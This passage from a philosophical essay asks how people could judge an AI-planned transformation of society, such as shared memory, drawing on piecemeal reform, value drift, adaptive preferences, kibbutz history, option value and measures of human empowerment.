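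The planner could answer the panel's factual questions and argue both for and against the plan. But human witnesses disagree partly because they have had different experiences, and a panel can learn from those differences. A farmer may notice something about a crop that a geneticist has missed. Two advocates supplied by the same planner would draw on the same forecasts, so hearing both would add arguments but no independent experience. The planner could also predict the testimony of people who would live under the plan, but the panel would then be relying on their later approval.

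A larger panel doesn't solve this. Suppose a plan really is good or bad, and each of 15 members independently has a probability $p$ of judging it correctly. The chance that a majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}p^k(1-p)^{15-k}$$

This is about 79% if $p$ is 0.6, but only 21% if $p$ is 0.4. Voting makes a group more reliable than its members if they tend to be right, and less reliable if they tend to be wrong. If the members all find shared memory repellent simply because it is strange, adding more people who react the same way makes a mistake more likely. Discussion might correct the shared reaction, but that usually requires someone who knows better, and here nobody has the relevant experience.

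Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests that assemblies are best at stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures. An accurate planner could diagnose those failures, leaving the assembly with the work Xiyue thinks it does best. But to say how much risk to mental privacy is acceptable, members need some idea of how bad losing it would be. The first people who could tell them from experience would be volunteers in a pilot project, whose values the experience might already have changed.

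## Changing the world slowly enough for values to keep pace

The reviewers may be able to put off judging the shared-memory world. They could approve one small change, see how people live with it, and only then consider the next. The argument is that people can judge a world slightly different from their own, even though nobody can judge a very distant one, and that many small changes can add up to a large one. The chain of delegates used a similar idea, but most of its steps existed only in the planner's forecasts, whereas here people live through every step.

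### Popper and Gaus on nearby worlds

In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper defended *piecemeal social engineering* against plans to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that piecemeal reformers change one institution at a time to address a concrete problem such as unemployment, then watch the results and adjust. If they changed everything at once, they couldn't tell which change had caused which result. Popper also thought that planners who redesign a whole society end up trying to redesign its people, who never behave quite as the blueprint requires.

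The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that people have reliable knowledge only of societies close to their own. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that can use markets, officials or votes to decide each of four things: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. This gives 81 possible combinations. Officials now provide the public goods, markets decide the other three, and the society scores 50 for justice. Some members believe that putting everything except private goods to a vote would score 100. Voting on public goods would bring the society closer to this ideal, but its score might fall to 40 if the rich controlled the votes. Letting officials set incomes might raise the score to 60 but lead away from the ideal.

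Gaus thinks people can estimate the 40 and the 60, because those societies resemble theirs. They can't be nearly as sure of the 100, and they will almost certainly reassess the ideal drastically as they approach it.

An accurate planner weakens this case for small steps. Popper feared unforeseen consequences, and Gaus doubted that anyone could know how a very different society would work, but the planner can predict both for reviewers. It can't solve the problem that people's view of the ideal changes along the way. Going slowly also doesn't remove Popper's worry about redesigning people, since small steps change them too.

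Even a small step may be hard to judge. Gaus borrows a model from biology in which an organism has $N$ genes and the effect of each depends on $K$ others. When $K=0$, changing one gene usually makes little difference to the organism's fitness, but when $K=N-1$, its fitness after the change is unrelated to its fitness before. Institutions that interact strongly are like genes with a high $K$. Letting married couples exchange one memory a week would be a small change to marriage, but a doctor's spouse would learn patients' secrets, and anyone who confided in a married friend would risk the friend's spouse finding out.

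Piecemeal reform can also get stuck. Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (*Pursuing social progress*, 2026) simulated reformers moving around a 33-by-33 grid of possible societies, where neighbouring squares represented similar societies. Piecemeal reformers moved to the best neighbouring square and stopped when no neighbour was better than their own. Ideal-seekers knew where the best society was and moved to the best of the three neighbouring squares closest to that society. In a second experiment, some squares were impossible to enter.

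| | Piecemeal reformers | Ideal-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal, no obstacles | 35% | 100% |
| Reached the ideal, with obstacles | 31% | 67% |
| Steps that made things worse, no obstacles | 0% | 17% |
| Ended worse off than they began, with obstacles | 0% | 6% |

Without obstacles, the piecemeal reformers ended up, on average, in a society with about 73% of the ideal's value. That shortfall may be acceptable in return for never making anything worse. But the simulation fixes the value of every society in advance, and Hankins and colleagues say that telling the ideal-seekers where to go is very generous to them. Reviewers don't know these values or where the ideal lies, and their own ideas of what counts as an improvement may change as society does.

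### Twenty accepted steps

Karnofsky suggests that someone from 300 years ago might feel all right about the modern world after living through every change. He thinks people are entirely justified in resisting a very different world until they have been through such a process. Gradual change could plausibly have this effect on people, but a series of acceptable steps doesn't necessarily lead to an acceptable outcome.

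Suppose a society's values lie on a line, starting at 0. Each generation accepts any change of one unit from its own values, and its children grow up with values that fit the new world. The first generation would reject any world more than five units away. After twenty steps, each approved by the generation that took it, the society has reached 20, four times as far as the first generation would have allowed.

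The chain of delegates could drift in the same way, with each delegate caring slightly less about privacy than the last. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests a remedy in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. In his example, Gandhi is offered a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Before taking any, Gandhi could set a limit of five pills and deter himself from breaking it, perhaps by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

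Small steps don't have to add up to a large change. If each generation's values moved one unit in a random direction, the chance of being more than five units from the start after twenty steps would be only about 26%. To move them twenty units, something must push the same way every time. A planner that knew which changes each generation would accept could provide that push without ever proposing a change that people would refuse.

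People may also let a step happen without approving of it. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh distinguishes slopes where earlier decisions change people's attitudes from slopes where people tolerate small changes. Reviewers who count a lack of protest as approval would confuse the two.

The example also assumes that nobody looks ahead. With an accurate planner, every generation can see where the path leads. Suppose that refusing a step ends the path for good, and that every generation rejects a final outcome more than five units from its own values. We can work backwards from the end:

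- People at 15 or beyond continue to 20, which is at most five units away.
- People at 14 stop, because continuing would lead to 20, six units away.
- People at 9 to 13 continue, because they expect the path to end at 14. People at 8 stop.
- People at 3 to 7 continue, because they expect the path to end at 8. People at 2 stop.

The society therefore never gets past 2, although the first generation would have accepted 5. A limit that later generations couldn't move would let the society go further, because people at 2 could continue without fear of ending up at 8.

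But a limit at 5 gives the first generation's values permanent authority. A slave-owning society that set one might have ruled out abolition. If the last generation judges instead, almost any path will pass, because its values will fit wherever the path ended. Asking each generation only about its own step seems fairer, because people then decide about changes they will live with. That is a good argument that the process was legitimate, but much weaker evidence that the world at 20 is good.

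### Learning or adjusting

Later approval would be better evidence if people had learned something on the way, but they may only have developed adaptive preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference changes because he can't have the grapes, not because he has learned anything about them, and he doesn't choose or notice the process.

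Martha Nussbaum describes a more serious case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Malnourished women in rural India had no reliable supply of clean water, but they didn't consider their conditions unhealthy and weren't angry about them. They became less content after a government programme taught them about their situation, which a satisfaction survey would have counted as a loss.

Elster offers a way to tell learning from adjustment. Suppose a villager moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If she would prefer the village again after moving back, she had only got used to the city, whereas a preference based on what she learned about both ways of life should survive the return. Reviewers could ask the planner whether people who had shared memories for ten years would still prefer sharing after ten years with private minds. But a preference can also last because of addiction or indoctrination,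 and people who had absorbed the memories of thousands of lives might never get back to anything like a private mind.

Elster also cares whether people were free to do otherwise. If people came to love sharing memories while private life remained a real option, their preference would not be sour grapes. Under the full shared-memory plan, their preference might be sour grapes, because they could no longer choose to keep their minds private.

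Nussbaum relies less on how a preference formed. She judges lives by a list of things people should be able to do and be, including being in good health and forming their own idea of a good life. Her list explains what was wrong in the Indian villages even though the women didn't complain. Her standard works well for clean water, which reviewers already understand. To apply it to shared memory, someone would have to decide whether a person can form her own idea of a good life with thousands of other people's lives in her head.

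None of these tests is decisive, but reviewers should give little weight to approval that would disappear once people learned the facts or had a real alternative.

### Approval from the end of the path

*Constructive Alignment* turns later approval into a formal requirement for an AI system that influences a person. Let $\tau$ be the path the person's life takes and $\theta_T$ their preferences at the end of it. If $D(\tau;\theta_T)$ measures how dissatisfied they are with the path when they look back, the system may follow a policy only if

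$$D(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of regret allowed. This lets people accept something unpleasant that they will later be glad of, such as learning an instrument, and rules out pleasures they will regret.

This requirement has the usual weakness of approval in hindsight, because the path helps to produce $\theta_T$. In the twenty-step example, the last generation would have been just as satisfied if the steps had led to −20. The requirement is still useful for rejecting plans, since a path is probably bad if even the people it shaped regret it.

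*Constructive Alignment* therefore adds limits on influence. Let $d_t$ be the distance at time $t$ between the preferences the person is expected to have with the AI system and those they would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The limits are

$$d_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} d_t\le B$$

In the formula, $\delta_{\max}$ limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any time, although the paper presents it as a limit on how fast they change. The first generation needs the limit on distance. If its values would otherwise have stayed at 0, setting $\delta_{\max}=5$ stops the society at 5, however small its steps are. A speed limit of one unit per step would have let it reach 20.

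These limits depend on the baseline. If values would have drifted to 20 without any AI system, as they might if Hanson's worries about cultural drift are right, the same formula allows anything from 15 to 25. The paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination, and that someone still has to decide which changes are improvements. Its mathematics also covers only one person and an AI system. The paper leaves to future work the harder case of a society, where people also change one another's preferences.

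### A century of change in a decade

Moral attitudes can change quickly. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. Both figures rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. These shifts are unusually large, and American attitudes to abortion have moved much less.

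According to *Constructive Alignment*, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that early experience shapes people's core values, so societies change as new generations replace old ones. Generational replacement can't easily explain the whole 44-point rise in support for same-sex marriage over 27 years. If adulthood lasts about 60 years, about 45% of adults are replaced in that time. Replacement alone could produce the rise only if nearly everyone who died opposed same-sex marriage and nearly everyone who came of age supported it, so many people must have changed their minds.

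AI could make the world change much faster than this. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, William MacAskill imagines the technological progress of the past century happening in ten years. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day, but human reasoning and institutions would not have sped up. He compares this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and a half a day. MacAskill recommends slowing down. He thinks economic growth of about 10% a year would be a good pace, but takes seriously arguments that AI could push it above 100%.

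At that speed, the argument for small steps fails because people have too little time to adjust between them. Suppose people's values can move one unit every 30 years, about a generation, but the shared-memory plan has twenty steps over 60 years, one every three years. When the second step is due, people's values have moved only 0.1 units. That step would put the world 1.9 units from their values, so they would refuse it. They might accept all twenty steps at a rate of one per generation, but this would take 600 years.

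About 60 million people die each year, so if the plan's medicine could prevent half of those deaths, each decade of waiting would mean 300 million preventable deaths. More time gives people a better chance to learn about the changes and argue over them, but it also lets people get used to them.

### Which problems come first

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) raises a different objection to piecemeal reform. Solving the most urgent problem first is sensible when problems arrive one at a time, but during a transition to superintelligence many huge problems would arrive together. People would have to choose between them, for example by deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. MacAskill argues that piecemeal reform can't resolve such choices, or might favour quick gains at the expense of the long term.

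Popper's rule for setting priorities was to reduce misery before trying to increase happiness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people could agree more easily about misery because they know it from experience, whereas new forms of happiness are "theoretical, unreal things". The rule suits reviewers, who know what cancer is like but not what it is like to share a stranger's childhood. It supports the plan's medicine much more than its exchange of memories.

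It doesn't settle MacAskill's question, though, because speeding up AI might reduce disease but make war more likely, and both cause misery. Popper also rejected treating one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. That makes it hard to justify letting people die of curable diseases so that their descendants can choose more wisely.

MacAskill would prioritize things that are useful whatever people later decide they want, such as avoiding war and reflecting on their values. Reformers could still pursue these one institution at a time, so his objection is mainly to working without any view of the long term. In *Social Reform in a Complex World* (2020), the philosopher Jacob Barrett similarly finds problem-solving alone unsatisfactory, but he thinks people can't identify an ideal society reliably enough to aim for it.

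This again suggests starting the shared-memory plan with the medicine and leaving memory exchange for later. But the treatments would also affect the later decisions. If people lived for 300 years, new generations would replace old ones much more slowly, and some of the people who approved the first step could still be voting on the tenth. Like the people Karnofsky imagines, they would have lived through every change, and they could say which later steps they would once have refused.

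## Trying new arrangements locally before adopting them everywhere

A society could let some people adopt a new way of life while everyone else carries on as before. If everyone changed together, however slowly, nobody would still be living the old way for comparison. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued for "different experiments of living" in *On Liberty* (1859), in a passage that Lee reprints in *Experiments in Living*. He wanted people to find out in practice what each way of life was worth. He limited this freedom to matters that don't mainly concern other people, and to experiments that don't injure them.

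### What Mill's own life tested

*John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) uses Mill's youth to show how experience can count against a theory of what is good. Mill's father brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ in value only by their amount. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for succeeded, and realised that he wouldn't. He fell into a depression that Bentham's theory neither explained nor cured. Poetry helped him recover, and he came to think that some pleasures are better in kind because they involve recognising something as beautiful or noble. On Anderson's reading, the crisis tested both views of the good and favoured Mill's later one, because only that view let him make sense of what had happened to him.

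Schliesser (2024) remarks in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* on how first-personal this kind of experiment in living is. With only one subject, we can't rule out that Mill's depression would have lifted anyway. But Mill had an advantage over reviewers of an unfamiliar plan, because he had lived by both ideas and could say what the first one lacked.

### Communities that people can leave

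In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a political system based on experiments in living. People form whatever communities they like, and a minimal state protects their rights and enforces their contracts. Anyone unhappy with their community can leave and start another. Nobody has to know in advance which community is best. The highest-scoring utopia in Karnofsky's survey was built around individual freedom and resembled Nozick's.

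Karnofsky also imagines a version in which leaving is very easy. Every citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without evils such as disease and hunger, and another to constant pleasure. The other two lead to worlds in between, both full of elaborate art and games, with much calmer people in one of them. Citizens also choose how they will reconsider. One might remember the waiting room and return whenever she silently recites a pass code. Another might forget it but be returned to it after ten years, free to resume her life or try a different door. People live long enough for about two tries of 60 to 70 years behind each door, and anyone can design new worlds.

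This removes most of the practical obstacles to leaving, but the person who returns to the waiting room may have changed. After ten years of constant pleasure, she might go straight back through the same door whether or not the life behind it was good. She could guard against this by choosing a stricter rule at the start, such as spending a year behind another door before deciding whether to go back.

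### Children's houses on the kibbutz

The Israeli kibbutzim are a real case somewhat like Nozick's. A kibbutz is a self-governing village, usually of several hundred people, whose founders chose to join and could leave. For decades, most kibbutzim had children sleep away from their parents, and nearly all gave members equal incomes whatever work they did.

*"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) describes the sleeping arrangements for kibbutz children. Three or four children shared a bedroom in a children's house, where they also ate and washed, and they spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents. At night, two women looked after all the children under 12 on the kibbutz, using intercoms and making rounds, and different women took over each week. The founders wanted to protect children, free women from childcare and prepare the next generation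 for communal life.

Researchers later compared 23 mother-infant pairs from kibbutzim with communal sleeping and 25 from kibbutzim where infants slept at home. In a standard test of attachment, they briefly separated each infant from its mother and observed how it responded when she returned. In the communal group, 48% of infants were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of those who slept at home. The samples were small and the researchers did not assign families at random, but the groups were similar in daytime care and infant temperament.

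The lasting effects seem smaller. Aviezer and colleagues report that people who grew up in children's houses generally functioned well as adults, though some studies found less emotional intensity in their relationships. *Attachment in context* (van IJzendoorn, 1994) reports that adults raised on a kibbutz differed very little from those raised elsewhere. That similarity was a failure by the founders' own standard, because they had hoped to raise a new type of human being.

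By the early 1990s, only 3 of about 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping for children. *End of the kibbutz dream* (Cockburn, 1997) reports that the last, Baram, gave it up in 1997, mainly under pressure from mothers. *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children* (Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn, 2002) argues that the practice was bound to end because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children.

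That is probably too strong, since Baram kept the system for almost fifty years and one of its founders told Cockburn that Baram changed because it was the last one left. But there is good evidence that parents wanted their children at home. Many kibbutzim went deep into debt to enlarge family houses, even during an economic crisis. Pay can't explain Baram's decision either, because its members still received equal incomes after the children's houses closed. We can therefore learn a fair amount from this case about what parents valued, but less about which arrangement was better for the children.

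### Why equal pay declined

Equal pay lasted longer. Few kibbutzim had abandoned it before the mid-1990s, but 192 had changed to a "renewed" model by the start of 2010, according to The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100*. Renewed kibbutzim let members keep much of their earnings but tax them to support those with low incomes. *Collective and Integrated Kibbutzim* (Getz and Goldemberg, 2026), an annual survey, counts 26 collective kibbutzim and 7 of an "integrated" type at the end of 2025, together 12.5% of all kibbutzim. Four of these 33 had already decided to become renewed.

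Skilled people were the most likely to leave kibbutzim. In a sample of 1,577 working-age people who lived on one in 1983, 343 had left by 1995, and those with more education left more often. *The Limits of Equality*, by the economic historian Ran Abramitzky, finds that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more equality, partly because leavers had to give up their share of the wealth. He sees equal pay as insurance. It suits people who don't yet know how much they will be able to earn, but those who turn out to be highly productive have a reason to leave.

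A simple model shows why departures reveal little about how people value communal life. Suppose a member receives an equal share $y$, values communal life at $v$, would lose $L$ by leaving, and could earn $w$ outside. She stays if

$$y+v+L\ge w$$

With $y=100$, $v=20$ and $L=30$, she stays unless she could earn more than 150 elsewhere. If a debt crisis reduces $y$ to 90 and $L$ to 10, that limit falls to 120. An engineer who could earn 140 elsewhere would now leave, though she values communal life as much as before. Staying is just as hard to interpret, because before the crisis someone who disliked communal life ($v=-20$) would still have stayed if she could earn only 100 elsewhere.

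Kibbutzim faced a debt crisis in the 1980s, and a high-tech boom in the 1990s raised the salaries that skilled members could earn elsewhere. The decline of equal pay is therefore strong evidence that equal pay is hard to sustain when productive people have better offers, but much weaker evidence that people live worse lives under it.

Kibbutz members' opinions also changed when their pay systems did. *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior and Free Market Norms* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim. Because kibbutzim changed their pay systems in different years, the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. The switch increased support for full privatisation by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, or 22%. Older and less educated members changed their views about as much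 as others, although they stood to fall behind higher earners. Switching required a 75% vote, and some of the change in opinion came during the roughly two years of debate beforehand, with more afterwards.

Members may have learned something, since they reported better living standards and work habits after the change. Their approval was also selective, as support for looking after weaker members rose while support for common ownership of farms and factories stayed about the same. But the reformed kibbutzim kept both a safety net and common ownership, so members could have given the same answers because they had got used to the new system.

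### What a trial needs to be informative

A local trial can guide a decision about the whole world only if participants can leave and can still compare the new life with the old one. The trial must also last long enough for its main effects to appear, and those effects must persist when everyone takes part.

A formal right to leave may not be enough. Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report* explains that people who left a kibbutz could take their skills but not their house. Even when leaving is easy, it can distort the results. If 100 people join a community, 40 leave unhappy and 54 of the remaining 60 are satisfied, a survey of residents will show 90% satisfaction, even though only 54% of those who joined were satisfied. Organisers therefore have to follow up with the people who left too.

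Kibbutz members could compare their lives with life elsewhere because most served in the army and some worked outside the kibbutz. A community that hides the alternatives can have contented members who don't know what they are missing. Even people who know the alternatives well may judge them by standards they acquired during the trial.

Short trials tend to test a new arrangement on enthusiasts. The founders of the kibbutzim believed strongly in equality, but later generations, born there, were less committed. Anyone who judged equal pay after its first ten years would have missed this. Yet a trial long enough to reveal such effects also gives participants more time to adopt the values of the place.

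Results can change when a programme expands. Suppose a charity picks the best 100 of 1,000 applicants to tutor pupils in a few schools, and the pupils' test scores rise by 10 points. A national programme that needs 900 tutors would have to hire nearly everyone who applied. If the other 800 tutors raise scores by only 1 point, the average gain falls to 2 points, although the tutoring method is the same.

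Expanding the kibbutz system to a whole country could make it work better or worse. Engineers could no longer leave for better-paid jobs in nearby cities, so equal pay might last longer. But gossip and disapproval, which discourage people from slacking in a village, would work less well in a city of a million.

### A shared-memory town

Suppose the planner proposes to test memory exchange in one town of volunteers. They would probably care less about privacy than most people do. If 2% of the population would volunteer and 90% of them would be glad they did, but only 30% of everyone else would be, the approval rate across the whole population would be

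$$0.02\times 0.90+0.98\times 0.30\approx 31\%$$

The town's own survey would report 90%. Organisers could draw lots to decide which volunteers share memories first and which wait, but this would show only how sharing affects people who want to try it.

An accurate planner could predict the 31% without building the town. The trial's main benefit would be that reviewers could question people who had lived both ways. But a volunteer who moved away would still remember other people's lives, and they would still remember hers, so she couldn't fully return to a private mind. And if she recommended sharing, it might be because sharing had changed her.

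The town would also differ from the world it was supposed to test. Its first residents would exchange memories of lives they had lived in private. Under the full plan, later generations would mostly receive memories of lives that people had already shared. Residents of the town could still visit friends with private minds, and anyone who refused to share could live almost anywhere else.

Mill's limit on experiments is also a problem for sharing memories, because people's memories include many others who never volunteered. In a smaller trial, two people could exchange one memory after everyone in it had agreed. This would put fewer people at risk but reveal little about the effects of sharing memories for centuries.

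Some plans can't be tried locally. A country that abolishes its army learns what it is like to be unarmed among armed neighbours, but it learns little about a world without armies. Particles released into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet spread beyond the country that released them. Reviewers could test parts of such plans, but rejecting every plan they couldn't test as a whole would rule out many solutions to global problems as well as many mistakes.

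### Children born into a trial

A trial that lasts decades will probably include children who never agreed to take part. Mill was such a child, since his father began the experiment. Ofra Yechieli, who lived in Baram's children's house from infancy to 18, says in The Independent's *It worked, but there's simply less idealism around now* that it worked for her, but that children with special needs could feel neglected. Ten of the 16 children in her group were still members of the kibbutz when she was 31. When the adults voted to end communal sleeping, she says, the older children wanted to keep it but had no vote.

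All children grow up under arrangements that other people chose, so their lack of consent can't be a decisive objection. It matters more whether they can choose differently as adults. Nozick thought that children must somehow learn about the alternatives to their community, and recognised that the community might not want them to. Young people from the kibbutzim met other ways of life during military service and could then move to a city. Someone who had exchanged memories since infancy could also move to a city, but she couldn't return to a private mind because she had never had one.

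The organisers could forbid participants to have children during the trial. They would then learn nothing directly about people who grow up exchanging memories, though nearly everyone would grow up that way after a few generations under the full plan.

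## Judging plans by the choices they leave open

Reviewers could object to the shared-memory plan because it leaves people no way back to a private mind, even without deciding whether life under it would be good. When they can't tell which of two worlds would be better, they could prefer the plan that leaves people better able to understand their situation, choose between real alternatives and reverse what they regret. An accurate planner can describe the choices people will have, and the reviewers can leave the harder judgment of which world is better to people who may know more.

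### A waystation instead of a destination

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia*, published by Forethought, applies this idea to a whole society. He defines a viatopia as an intermediate state that puts society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager may not know what she wants to do with her life but still know that a good education will keep her options open, and lost hikers should climb to higher ground even if they don't know which way is home.

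The philosopher John Rawls used *primary goods* to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for the equivalent for societies. His candidates include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants many different futures to stay possible, and better arguments to win out over time. One version of viatopia is the *long reflection*, which he and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier, where people make the world safe from catastrophe and then debate what a flourishing society would be.

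Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it. MacAskill thinks this has gone badly since Plato's *Republic*, and that any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to our wiser descendants. He intends viatopia to give the direction he thinks piecemeal reform lacks, without fixing a destination.

The main danger for such a society is *lock-in*, a state in which people can no longer practically change their values or institutions. A dictatorship with an unbeatable army could cause it, and so could a plan that ends private minds if nobody could later restore them. But MacAskill's provisional list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements for reflection, which is a mild form of lock-in. Fixing how people decide seems much better than fixing what they decide, but the procedure still affects the outcome. If changing a law takes 75% of the vote, a change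 that 70% of people want will fail.

### What waiting is worth

Economists use *option value*, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, to calculate when keeping it open is worthwhile. The version that matters here comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In the standard case, someone has to decide whether to build on wilderness without knowing how much people will value it later. If they leave the land alone now, they can still build next year, but they can't undo the building. If they expect to learn more, leaving the land alone has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. According to guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

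Suppose an irreversible change is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting now is worth

$$0.5\times 10+0.5\times(-8)=1$$

Waiting costs 1. If it reveals the truth, the reviewers go ahead only when the change is good, so waiting is worth

$$0.5\times 10+0.5\times 0-1=4$$

But waiting may give only a signal that is right 60% of the time. The reviewers get a favourable signal half the time, and going ahead is then worth $0.6\times 10+0.4\times(-8)=2.8$. After an unfavourable signal they should refuse. Waiting is therefore worth $0.5\times 2.8-1=0.4$, less than the 1 they would get by acting immediately. If a signal with accuracy $q$ is good enough to change their decision, waiting is worth $9q-5$, which is better than acting immediately only if $q$ is more than two-thirds.

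*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning from the value of waiting. If the reviewers waited and learned nothing, they would go ahead anyway and end up with 0. Learning the truth is therefore worth 4 once they have decided to wait, but waiting is only 3 better than acting now. With the 60% signal, learning is still worth 0.4, but waiting is worse than acting now.

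A long reflection could last many such periods. If each decade subtracts 1 from the total value and has a probability $p$ of revealing the truth, waiting until that happens is worth $5-1/p$ on average. That is more than 1 only if $p$ is above 25%.

So the case for waiting depends on what the reviewers would learn. An accurate planner could already give them nearly every fact they might wait for, so they would have to learn something about value, perhaps by arguing with one another or living with related changes. They might, but opinions can change without becoming more accurate. If ten more years with private minds would make the reviewers reject shared memory whether or not it was good, their rejection would not be evidence that it was bad.

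The wilderness case is also easier to judge because only building is irreversible. Rejecting the shared-memory plan, even temporarily, is irreversible for the people who die while the reviewers deliberate, because they lose every later choice.

### Four ways to measure choice

To compare plans by the choices they leave open, reviewers need some way to say which plan leaves more. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. Someone with a preference for flexibility never thinks a menu worse than a smaller part of it, and may prefer two menus combined to either alone. Under his conditions, she chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu $A$ can then be written as

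$$V(A)=\sum_{t} p_t \max_{x\in A} u_t(x)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that she will have tastes $t$, and $u_t(x)$ is how much she would then value option $x$.

The reviewer's present self rates the status quo 6 and a new world 2, while her later self would rate them 3 and 9. If she thinks she is equally likely to have either set of tastes when she chooses, having both worlds available is worth $(6+9)/2=7.5$, compared with 5.5 for the new world alone.

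This measure assumes that the options available to a person don't affect her tastes. If a planner first makes everyone love sharing memories, nobody will choose a private mind, so the planner can then abolish private minds without lowering its score.

The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed a measure of freedom in 1990 that doesn't use tastes. They assumed that all menus with one option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than one, and that adding the same new option to two menus never changes which offers more. They proved that the only ranking that fits these assumptions is by the number of options. This is hard to accept, because it gives a traveller who can take a train or a red car exactly as much freedom as one who can take a red car or an otherwise identical blue one.

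*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much control a person's actions give them over what happens next. If $a$ is the person's action and $s'$ is the later state of the world, it is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(a;s')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about the later state from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. Someone choosing among eight doors has $\log_2 8=3$ bits of empowerment if each door leads to a different room, and zero bits if they all lead to the same corridor.

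*Attainable utility preservation* is a rule for limiting an AI system's side effects. The system gets a set of extra goals, and before each action it estimates how well it could pursue each goal afterwards. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is that estimate for goal $i$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The system pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which discourages it from accumulating power. But these are the system's own abilities, and it could keep all of them while people lost theirs.

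| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for flexibility | The best option under each possible future taste | Options that nobody will come to want |
| Pattanaik and Xu | The number of options | How good or how different they are |
| Empowerment | Later states that a person's actions can determine | Whether anyone would want those states |
| Attainable utility preservation | Changes in an AI system's ability to pursue goals | People's own abilities |

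### AI systems that try to empower people

Some researchers have built AI systems meant to increase people's control without knowing what they want. The most practical example is the coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). Programmers complain that assistants write large blocks of code based on a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs on programs people had written, using another language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code was. The assistant learned to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer would have a real decision to make.

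In a test, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted less of the code they had accepted. When a language model simulated the programmer, the new training raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. These results are encouraging, but the reviewers' difficulty is that they don't know what they want, whereas the programmers already knew what they wanted to build and so mainly needed an assistant that didn't interfere.

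Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could reach. If $p_g$ is the chance that she would reach goal $g$ if she wanted it, her power is

$$W=\log_2\sum_g p_g^2$$

The square gives more weight to reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, but someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results between them, has 0 bits.

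Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. They also worked out that their robot wouldn't offer people as many options as possible, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. In their model, a fairly careless chooser would get about 6 options and a more careful one about 19.

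A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives similar formulas from explicit principles and shows how they could apply to a population. Total power is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}$$

where $W_h$ is the power of person $h$, and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose one person loses her only two-way choice. With $\xi=1$, no gain to one other person who started with the same choice can make up for this, but large gains to two such people can. To protect her against any gains to 8 billion such people, $\xi$ would have to be about 33. Someone has to decide how much protection she deserves, and counting choices won't settle that.

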